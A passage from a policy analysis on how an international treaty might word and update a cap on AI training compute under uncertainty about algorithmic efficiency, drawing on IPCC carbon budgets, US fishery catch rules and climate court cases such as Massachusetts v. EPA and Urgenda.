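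| Range | No training run may use more than 2 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. |
| Table by probability | A cap of 10²³ FLOP has a 50% chance of being low enough, and a cap of 3 × 10²² FLOP has an 83% chance. |
| Number at a stated percentile | No training run may use more than 3 × 10²² FLOP, the highest cap with an 83% chance of being low enough. |

**A bare number** passes all of California's tests. A developer can compare it with the planned compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the count afterwards. Scher and colleagues note that arms treaties often use fixed quantities because they prevent arguments about what a vaguer phrase means. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

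But a bare number doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Nobody can tell how much of MIRI's margin is for algorithmic progress and how much is for uncertainty about where the danger begins. If better measurements halved the uncertainty about *g*, there would be no agreed way to decide how far to move the cap. A government that wanted a higher cap could dismiss any part of the margin as padding. MIRI acknowledges the uncertainty in its commentary, where it calls the cap a gamble, but the commentary isn't binding.

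**A confidence level** seems the worst of the five formats. It makes the cap no easier to enforce, since an inspector would apply the same number with or without it. It isn't very honest either, because readers couldn't tell whether the confidence referred to the estimate of *g*, to the link between compute and capability, or to the chance that the cap would prevent a disaster. Delegates would also have one more thing to bargain over. A government that had lost the argument about the number could still ask for "low confidence" and quote it later when it wanted the cap raised.

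**A range** better reflects the uncertainty in *g*, but a developer planning a run of 10²³ FLOP couldn't tell whether the run was legal. Most developers would presumably treat the top of the range, 5 × 10²³ FLOP, as the cap. Negotiators would know this and argue mainly about the top.

A range can work as a cap if each end has its own rule. Governments could ban runs above the top, allow those below the bottom, and require approval for anything in between. The draft treaty already has a band like this from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, although MIRI didn't derive it from the uncertainty in *g*. MIRI chose the lower limit partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each run in the band, so a wider band would give both governments more chances to bargain over individual runs.

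### Carbon budgets: a table by probability

Climate scientists already attach probabilities to emissions limits. A remaining carbon budget is the most carbon dioxide people can still emit while keeping warming below a given level with a given probability. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* lists the following budgets, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted from the start of 2020.

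| Warming limit | 17% chance | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7°C | 1,450 | 1,050 | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

Emitting 900 billion tonnes of CO2 gives an 83% chance of staying below 2°C, but only a 17% chance of staying below 1.5°C. People would therefore learn very little from a government's announcement of a 900-billion-tonne budget if it left out the temperature target and the probability of meeting it.

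RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, points out that choosing a carbon budget requires at least two value judgements, about how much warming to avoid and how likely avoiding it should be. The IPCC makes neither judgement in its table of budgets, so governments could approve the table without agreeing on which budget to use. This may have made approval easier.

The percentages leave out some of the uncertainty. According to a note under the table, they don't cover how the climate will respond after emissions reach net zero, which could change the budgets by 420 billion tonnes either way. That is nearly as much as the entire budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. The percentages also only partly cover uncertainty about past warming and other greenhouse gases. Someone who reads the table without the note will think the chances are better understood than they are.

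The budgets also need frequent updates. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*, by Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues, put the 50% budget for 1.5°C at about 250 billion tonnes from January 2023, or about six years of emissions. Three years of emissions at that rate explain only half of the drop from 500 billion tonnes, so newer data and methods presumably account for the rest. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) gives the latest figure, 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, and emissions explain nearly all of the drop from 250 billion.

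A review body could publish a similar table for a compute cap. The table below starts from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and shows the cap after one year. The middle column uses a normal curve on a logarithmic scale for the uncertainty in *g*, and the last column uses one for the uncertainty in the halving time.

| Chance that the cap is low enough | Using Epoch AI's best guess (FLOP) | Using Ho and colleagues' interval of 5 to 14 months (FLOP) |
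|---|---|---|
| 17% | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 33% | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| 50% | 1.0 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 67% | 5.8 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 83% | 3.0 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²³ |

Much policy work assumes dividing the cap by 3 each year. If Epoch AI's guess is right, that has only about a 17% chance of being enough in the first year. The choice of column matters more than the choice of row. A cap of 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP has an 83% chance of being low enough in the last column and about a 21% chance in the middle one.

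The interval of 5 to 14 months describes an average for the years up to 2023, so it is a poor forecast for next year. A government that wanted a high cap could still defend the interval as the result of a statistical study and dismiss Epoch AI's figure as one researcher's judgement. So although a table by probability exposes the bargaining over risk, some of that bargaining could shift to the choice of distribution.

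Nobody can enforce the table until governments have chosen a row, so it is better suited to the scientific report they read before setting the cap.

### Catch limits: a number at a stated percentile

Fishery managers in the United States turn a probability into a legal limit. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, which is this year's catch at the fishing rate that should give the largest sustainable yield. They give this limit a probability distribution. The regional fishery council decides how large a chance of overfishing it will accept, and a scientific committee works out the catch that carries that chance. The Mid-Atlantic council describes the procedure in MAFMC (2015).

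The council can't override the result to get a bigger catch. Councils may not set a catch above the one their scientists recommend, according to MAFMC (2015), a longer report for the same council. The accepted chance of overfishing is also part of the federal regulations, as the Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) notes, so the council can't quietly change it each year to get the catch it wants.

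Suppose scientists estimate an overfishing limit of 10,000 tonnes and the council accepts a 40% chance of exceeding the true limit. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4 on a natural logarithmic scale, the permitted catch is about 9,000 tonnes. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the permitted catch is about 8,200 tonnes. Greater uncertainty automatically lowers the permitted catch, so people who want to catch more fish have a reason to support better surveys.

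A compute cap could also give developers who want larger training runs a reason to share their data. With Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50, the cap with an 83% chance of being low enough is 3.0 × 10²² FLOP. If better measurements kept the central estimate at 10 but narrowed the interval to between 5 and 20, that cap would double to 6.0 × 10²² FLOP. A government can cite uncertainty as a reason to put off lowering a cap written as a single number, but if the rule sets the cap at a percentile above 50%, more uncertainty lowers it.

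Ralston and colleagues (2011) wrote that few authorities had adopted rules of this kind. Their example is the International Whaling Commission, whose procedure for baleen whales sets the catch limit near the 40th percentile of a calculated distribution. This is only slightly cautious, since a limit at the 50th percentile would ignore the amount of uncertainty.

Fishery managers also trust some distributions more than others. The Mid-Atlantic council sorts its stock assessments into four levels, mainly by how well they handle uncertainty. At the top level, scientists derive the distribution from the assessment and the committee accepts it. For stocks with little more than catch records, the council uses ad hoc methods. The evidence on algorithmic efficiency would probably rank near the bottom of such a system, because the published distributions disagree so much and the broadest is a personal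 judgement.

Politics can also affect the calculation by influencing which estimates reviewers check. Simulations of fishery management suggest that unbiased advice becomes biased towards higher catches if reviewers give extra scrutiny mainly to assessments that call for large cuts. The effect is unlikely to ruin the advice, but it can make the stated chance of overfishing wrong. Delegates who kept sending back high estimates of *g* could bias a cap in the same way, even if every review was honest. A review body could guard against this by giving every estimate the same checks.

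If governments copied the fishery rules, they would agree on a percentile when they signed the treaty. The technical body would then calculate the cap each year, and the Executive Council could lower it but not raise it. Developers and inspectors would still have a single number. Because governments would settle the percentile before they knew the caps it would produce, they should find it harder to choose a level of risk that gives the cap they want. The main obstacle is that the United States or China might refuse to give up its veto.

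### Choosing the percentile

The right percentile depends on which mistake would cost more. Suppose a cap that is ten times too high does harm *a*, a cap that is ten times too low does harm *b*, and the harm grows in proportion to the error on a logarithmic scale. Let *p* be the chance that the cap is low enough. Lowering it a little further helps if it is still too high, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, and does harm if it is already low enough. Governments should keep lowering the cap until the expected benefit and harm are equal:

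*a*(1 − *p*) = *bp*, so *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The table applies this to Epoch AI's best guess.

| Cost of a cap that is too high, compared with one that is too low | Best value of *p* | Cap after one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 4 times as large | 80% | 3.5 × 10²² |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 2.0 × 10²² |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |

The formula can also show what an existing proposal implies about the relative harm of setting a cap too low or too high. A government that divided the cap by 3 would accept a 17% chance that it was low enough. With these assumptions, that is the best choice only if a cap that is too low does about five times as much harm as one that is too high. Few people who want a cap at all would agree with that. Those who favor dividing by 3 may believe that *g* is closer to 3, but then they should argue for a different distribution.

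MIRI argues that setting the cap too high is the worse mistake, mainly because it may be irreversible. Governments can raise a cap that is too strict, but they may be unable to contain a dangerous model once someone has trained it. Opponents can reply that a strict cap also does lasting damage. People may die of diseases that a permitted model would have helped to cure, and a country that finds the cap intolerable may leave the agreement, which would make everyone less safe. These arguments affect the ratio of *a* to *b*, and measuring algorithmic efficiency cannot settle them.

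The assumption that harm grows steadily with the error may also be wrong. If the danger begins suddenly at some level of capability, a cap slightly above that level could be almost as bad as one far above it. The best cap would then depend on where that level might be, as well as on the relative harm of setting the cap too high or too low.

A percentile also doesn't show how badly a cap might fail. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* makes a related point about fisheries, that the chosen probability of overfishing doesn't capture all the risks of a rule. Under the 83% cap, governments would divide the limit by about 33 in the first year. If the true *g* were 40, developers could slightly exceed the agreed level of effective compute, and if it were 200, they could reach about six times that level. The review body should therefore publish the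 likely size of a failure along with its probability.

The wording should also state what the percentage refers to. An 83% chance of keeping effective compute at the agreed level does not mean an 83% chance of preventing a dangerous model, because the starting cap of 10²⁴ FLOP may already be too high, and nobody has a credible estimate of how likely that is.

### When no single distribution is reliable

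These calculations all need a single probability distribution for *g*, and the evidence doesn't clearly support one. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) proposes a method for decisions of this kind, starting from the observation that scientists can be more confident in a wider range. A panel might have low confidence that efficiency rises by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, but high confidence that the factor is between 1 and 200.

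In this method, each confidence level corresponds to a set of probability distributions. The set for low confidence is small, and the sets for higher levels contain it and add more. The higher the stakes of a decision, the larger the set it has to take into account. The decision maker then compares the options under every distribution in that set, for example by choosing the one whose worst expected outcome is least bad.

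The two columns in the table of caps by probability give a simplified example. Suppose a panel trusted Ho and colleagues' interval a little more than Epoch AI's guess, but couldn't rule out either. For a duty to report training runs, where a mistake mostly means extra paperwork, governments might use only the interval and require an 83% chance, which would put the threshold at 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. For a ban, they might require an 83% chance under both distributions, and the cap would have to be 3.0 × 10²² FLOP, about nine times lower.

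High stakes don't always lead to a lower cap. They do in the example because it requires the cap to be low enough and leaves out the harm of making it too strict. A government that feared losing useful AI more than it feared a dangerous model could use the same large set of distributions and set a higher cap. The method determines how many possibilities to consider, but governments still have to weigh the two kinds of mistake.

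They would also have to decide how much confidence each kind of decision requires, which is another value judgement. Requiring very high confidence could produce a cap that nobody can enforce. If the set included MIRI's forecast of 2 to 200 times a year, the cap would have to be 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to have a 90% chance of being low enough, and an unmonitored cluster could reach that in a few days.

The method would require scientists to give several ranges for the same quantity, each with its own confidence level, which is more than IPCC authors usually provide. The IPCC came close in 2013, when it gave high confidence to its likely range for climate sensitivity and medium confidence to an upper limit. A review body could give such ranges for *g*, and the treaty could specify which confidence level governments had to use for each rule. The confidence level would then help determine the cap without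 appearing in its wording.

With an ordinary hedged finding, a government that opposed a lower cap would try to have the confidence level reduced. Under these rules, it would instead want the scientists to state high confidence in a narrow range of slow rates, because that would justify a higher cap. The scientists would have to resist pressure to claim more certainty than they had.

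## How hedged findings have fared in law and regulation

A government that opposed lowering a compute cap could quote the review body's doubts as a reason to wait. Officials have made this argument against climate rules, and the highest courts of the United States and the Netherlands rejected it because the law required governments to act before they were certain. Uncertainty still delayed the rules or influenced how strict they were. No court has reviewed a compute cap, so applying these cases to one is inference.

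### Doubt as a reason to wait

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for new vehicles if the agency's head judges that their emissions contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 1999, 19 private organisations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases under this provision. EPA refused in 2003, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007).

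EPA argued that it had no authority over greenhouse gases and that, even if it did, regulating them at that time would be unwise. Its second argument relied on a 2001 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The White House had asked the council where climate science was most and least certain. The council answered that greenhouse gases from human activities were causing temperatures to rise, but EPA gave decisive weight to the report's statement that a causal link between those gases and twentieth-century warming "cannot be unequivocally established".

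The council had called estimates of future warming tentative and open to adjustment "either upward or downward", so the warming could also turn out to be greater than estimated. EPA quoted this passage too, but used it only as a reason to wait.

In 2005, a federal appeals court sided with EPA, accepting that the agency could combine scientific uncertainty with policy considerations, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4. The majority held that EPA could decline to judge if the uncertainty was "so profound" that it prevented a reasoned judgment, but the agency would have to say so. The majority considered a preference for waiting because of "some residual uncertainty" irrelevant.

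The wording of the law helped the majority. Until 1977 the provision covered pollution "which endangers" the public. Congress then adopted the current, more protective wording to endorse a ruling that regulators should prevent harm even when they are not certain it will happen.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought EPA had already met the majority's test. He quoted more than a page of the agency's doubts and wrote that he could not conceive of what else the Court wanted it to say. He had a point. The majority did not explain how to tell residual uncertainty from profound uncertainty, and the Court might have upheld a more carefully written refusal.

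Chief Justice John Roberts used a different hedge to argue that Massachusetts had no right to sue. One of the state's experts had predicted that the sea would rise by 20 to 70 cm by 2100. Another had mapped the land at risk with a computer model whose error averaged about 30 cm and reached as much as 70 cm. Roberts found it hard to trust a predicted loss of land when the error could be as large as the rise. Three other justices agreed with him, so the experts' openness about the model's error could have helped the state lose the case.

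EPA's appeal to uncertainty failed in court, but the agency's refusal to regulate stood for more than three and a half years. The Court didn't order EPA to find that greenhouse gases were dangerous. The agency made that finding in December 2009, and its first standards applied to vehicles from the 2012 model year.

A similar delay would do more damage to a compute cap. If governments left a cap unchanged for as long as EPA's refusal stood, the effective compute it allowed would grow about 50-fold if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and about 3,700-fold if it rose tenfold each year. A treaty could reduce this risk by adopting the Court's test. A government that wanted to postpone lowering the cap would then have to argue that the evidence was too weak for any reasoned judgment about algorithmic efficiency, and a "medium confidence" rating would not be enough by itself.

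### A repeal that left the science alone

EPA's 2009 endangerment finding kept the law's cautious wording, concluding that climate change is "reasonably anticipated to endanger public health and welfare", as quoted in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026). Industry groups challenged the finding in court because they thought the evidence was too uncertain. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2012, in a ruling quoted in the blog post *DC Circuit Upholds EPA's Greenhouse Gas Regulations*. The judges held that some uncertainty was not enough to invalidate the finding, since the law was precautionary and the evidence came from the frontiers of science.

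In February 2026 EPA repealed the finding and all the vehicle greenhouse gas standards that depended on it. Its reasons differed from those in its August 2025 proposal.

| EPA decision | Scientific ground | Statutory ground |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to regulate, 2003 | The causal link "cannot be unequivocally established" | Greenhouse gases are not "air pollutants" under the act |
| Proposed repeal, 2025 | "Superseding" findings and uncertainties in the science | The act gives EPA no authority over these emissions |
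| Final repeal, 2026 | None | The act gives EPA no authority over these emissions |

DLA Piper (2026) explains that the final rule expressly declines to adopt the scientific findings in the proposal. If EPA has no authority over these emissions, the evidence about their effects is legally irrelevant. The endangerment finding therefore lost its legal force without EPA showing that it was wrong, and a higher confidence grade would not have prevented that. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* reports that opponents announced court challenges as soon as the rule came out.

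*The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the repeal, argues that some of the statutory arguments still depend on disputing climate science. EPA also called the vehicle standards futile. According to JD Supra's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*, the agency calculated that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would lower the global temperature by only about 0.037°C by 2100. It compared this with variability of 0.14°C in temperature measurements between 2016 and 2025. The comparison is poor because short-term variations reverse, while the reduction would last.

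Opponents of a lower cap could likewise accept the efficiency estimate but dispute the review body's power to act on it. That argument would be easier to make if the treaty only required the body to "consider" algorithmic progress. It would be safer for the treaty to state that a fall in the compute requirement is enough by itself to justify lowering the cap.

### The mild end of a range

The foundation Urgenda sued the Dutch government for doing too little about climate change. Its main evidence was an estimate in the IPCC's 2007 report that developed countries would need to bring their emissions in 2020 to 25–40% below the 1990 level to keep a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2°C. Urgenda asked for a cut of 40%, or at least 25%.

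In 2015, a Dutch district court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. It did not require a larger cut because it thought that would interfere with the government's freedom to choose policy. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld the order and described 25% as an "absolute minimum".

Judges had reasons unrelated to probability for choosing the lower end of the IPCC's range. The Supreme Court held that judges should intervene only in clear-cut cases, where a government had fallen below the lower limit of its fair share. Anyone who accepted the range accepted a cut of at least 25%, but could still dispute a cut of 30% or 40%.

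Whether this weakened the rule depends on what would have happened otherwise. The government had aimed for 30% until 2011, so the order required less than the government had once thought necessary. But the government had since lowered its target to 20% as part of an EU-wide goal, and without the range the judges might have had no figure to enforce. The Netherlands met the 25% target by the end of 2020 but later fell short of it, partly because emissions rose again after the Covid-19 lockdowns, according to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands*.

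The lower end of a range would be a much worse choice for a compute cap. If a review body reported that the yearly factor *g* was between 2 and 50 (Epoch AI's 80% interval) and governments adopted only the reduction that nobody disputed, they would halve the cap each year. The table shows how far effective compute would then exceed the agreed level.

| True yearly factor *g* | After 1 year | After 3 years |
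|---|---|---|
| 2 | no excess | no excess |
| 3 | 1.5 times the agreed level | 3.4 times |
| 10 | 5 times | 125 times |
| 50 | 25 times | about 15,600 times |

If Epoch AI's interval is right, halving the cap has only a 10% chance of being enough in the first year. The Dutch order required a reduction well above the government's own target, whereas halving the cap would be a smaller cut than the threefold reduction that much policy work already assumes.

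### Doubt as a reason to do more

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands also concluded that uncertainty called for stronger government measures as a precaution, rather than weaker ones. The temperature limits of 1.5°C and 2°C, and the greenhouse gas concentrations that go with them, were estimates, so the court pointed out that dangerous change could begin earlier, for example if ice melted faster than expected.

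The government's emissions forecast had a similar effect. It expected a reduction of 23% by 2020, with a margin of 19–27%, so it might have reached 25% without further action. The appeal court found that margin unacceptable because the dangers were so serious. It treated the range as evidence that the policy could fail, although a government can usually present such a range as evidence that it may be on track.

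The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it decided that Massachusetts could sue, writing that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". It cited an earlier ruling that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in its probability needed to justify a lawsuit.

The same kind of doubt can support delay or action, depending on which mistake the law treats as worse. Under the UN climate convention, governments should take precautionary measures, and the Dutch judges read their duties under the European Convention on Human Rights similarly. A compute treaty would probably need its own clause stating that uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency is no reason to leave the cap unchanged. A warning that efficiency may be rising more than twentyfold a year would then support a lower cap. Otherwise, a reluctant government could quote the warning's "limited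 evidence, low agreement" as proof that the rate is unknown.

Reporting the dangerous possibility could also backfire. If *g* were 60, developers would make up for a tenfold reduction in the cap in less than seven months, so an opponent could call the reduction futile. The Dutch government similarly argued that its own emissions cuts would hardly affect the climate. The judges answered that no reduction is negligible, since every tonne avoided leaves more of the carbon budget.

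That answer works less well for a cap. A small cut in emissions prevents a little warming wherever it happens, but a lower cap might prevent very little harm if it still allowed a dangerous model. Supporters of the lower cap would have to show that it was low enough to matter or that it gained useful time.

### Findings that survived later evidence

By the time the Dutch case reached the Supreme Court, the range was 12 years old. The government argued that the IPCC's next report, published in 2013 and 2014, had superseded it. That report gave no targets for 2020. It described warming as "likely" to stay below 2°C if greenhouse gas concentrations stabilised at about 450 parts per million by 2100.

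But 87% of the report's scenarios for reaching that concentration assumed that people would remove carbon dioxide from the air. The judges found that no technology could do this on a large enough scale and refused to base policy on those scenarios. For them, the assumption behind the estimate mattered more than the word "likely". A court could examine the traceable account behind an efficiency estimate in the same way.

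Scientists had also become more worried since 2007, and governments had adopted 1.5°C as the limit to strive for. This didn't undermine the order for 25%, because a finding that at least 25% is necessary stays true if the right figure is higher. Likewise, "the compute requirement falls at least twofold a year" would stay true if new evidence showed that the factor was 10, unlike "it falls threefold a year".

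A minimum estimate survives correction because it leaves out all higher values, but this also makes it a weak basis for a cap. A review body could publish the minimum as a finding, to protect its credibility, and calculate the cap from the full distribution.

### Why endorsed text is harder to escape

The UN climate conference decisions that repeated the IPCC's range mattered in the Dutch case, although neither they nor the range was legally binding. Governments had referred to the range in Bali in 2007, and at later conferences up to Paris in 2015 they endorsed the need for cuts of that size. In Durban in 2011, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol wrote "at least 25–40 per cent", which made the bottom of the range a minimum. The judges treated this agreement as common ground that should guide how they interpreted human rights law.

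The government's own statements also weakened its case. In 2009 a Dutch minister had told parliament that a cut of 25–40% was necessary to stay on a "credible track" towards 2°C. The government later lowered its target without giving a scientific reason. Having endorsed the finding, it had to explain why a smaller cut was still responsible, but was unable to do so.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave IPCC reports further standing in July 2025, when it answered the UN General Assembly's question about what international law requires governments to do about climate change. The judges adopted their answer unanimously, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), and recognised the IPCC's role in providing the best available science. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports that they had prepared by meeting privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim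 Skea, and eight other climate scientists.

According to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the court accepted that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity are "unequivocally the dominant cause" of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. In 2003 EPA had relied on scientists' refusal to use the word "unequivocally". Governments later approved "unequivocal" in the IPCC's 2021 summary, after a long argument. The approved wording alone doesn't explain the court's position, because the evidence had also become much stronger.

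Foster notes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that the standard of best available science also applies to deciding whether there is a risk of significant harm. An IPCC finding can therefore help determine what precautions a government owes to others. But the opinion is advisory and sets no emissions figure for any country. The judges did not have to turn a medium-confidence range into a single number, as regulators setting a compute cap would.

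The opinion also didn't stop the US repeal seven months later. EPA could leave the science alone and argue about domestic law.

Governments would probably find a review body's approved estimate hard to disown too, but approval could also keep an old number in use. Dutch judges still found a range from 2007 useful in 2019, but an estimate of *g* might be badly out of date after two years, so each approved estimate should expire on a fixed date.

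### Grades as bargaining chips

None of these court judgments shows anyone trading a confidence grade for something else. Evidence of such trades comes from IPCC approval sessions, where governments have fought over phrases such as "very high confidence" before the text reaches judges.

The danger to a cap would be greatest if the treaty required a particular confidence level before governments had to act. Suppose governments had to lower the cap only when scientists reported high confidence that the compute requirement was at least halving each year. The present evidence supports medium confidence, so the cap would not change. An opponent could block a reduction without refuting the estimate, by keeping the confidence level from rising to high.

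The US Supreme Court's test avoids this because it depends on whether there is enough information for a reasoned judgment. Scientists could have medium confidence in a finding and still give governments enough information to act. The test also leaves room for argument, but about the evidence rather than a single word.

### How far the comparison goes

Four cases are too few to show how often hedges weaken or strengthen rules, and these four are unusually prominent. If officials drop a proposal early because the science looks uncertain, there may be no court judgment, so prominent cases probably understate how often doubt prevents a rule.

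The US and Dutch courts could also give orders to their own governments. No court could order the United States or China to lower a compute cap unless that country had accepted its authority. The Dutch ruling relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which neither country has joined, and the American ruling relied on the wording of one statute and was decided by a single vote. A compute treaty would need its own rule about uncertainty and a way to settle disputes.

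A compute cap would also differ in timing, because it would take effect at once. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to give manufacturers time to develop the necessary technology, and the Dutch government had five years between the first order and the deadline. If governments lowered the cap to 10²³ FLOP, a developer who had planned a run at 5 × 10²³ FLOP could not lawfully start it the next day, and could not partially comply.

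Developers would therefore have strong grounds to demand a precise cap and some notice before it changed. Governments could announce each reduction a few months ahead, but they would have to base it on the efficiency they expected when it took effect, or the new cap would already be out of date.
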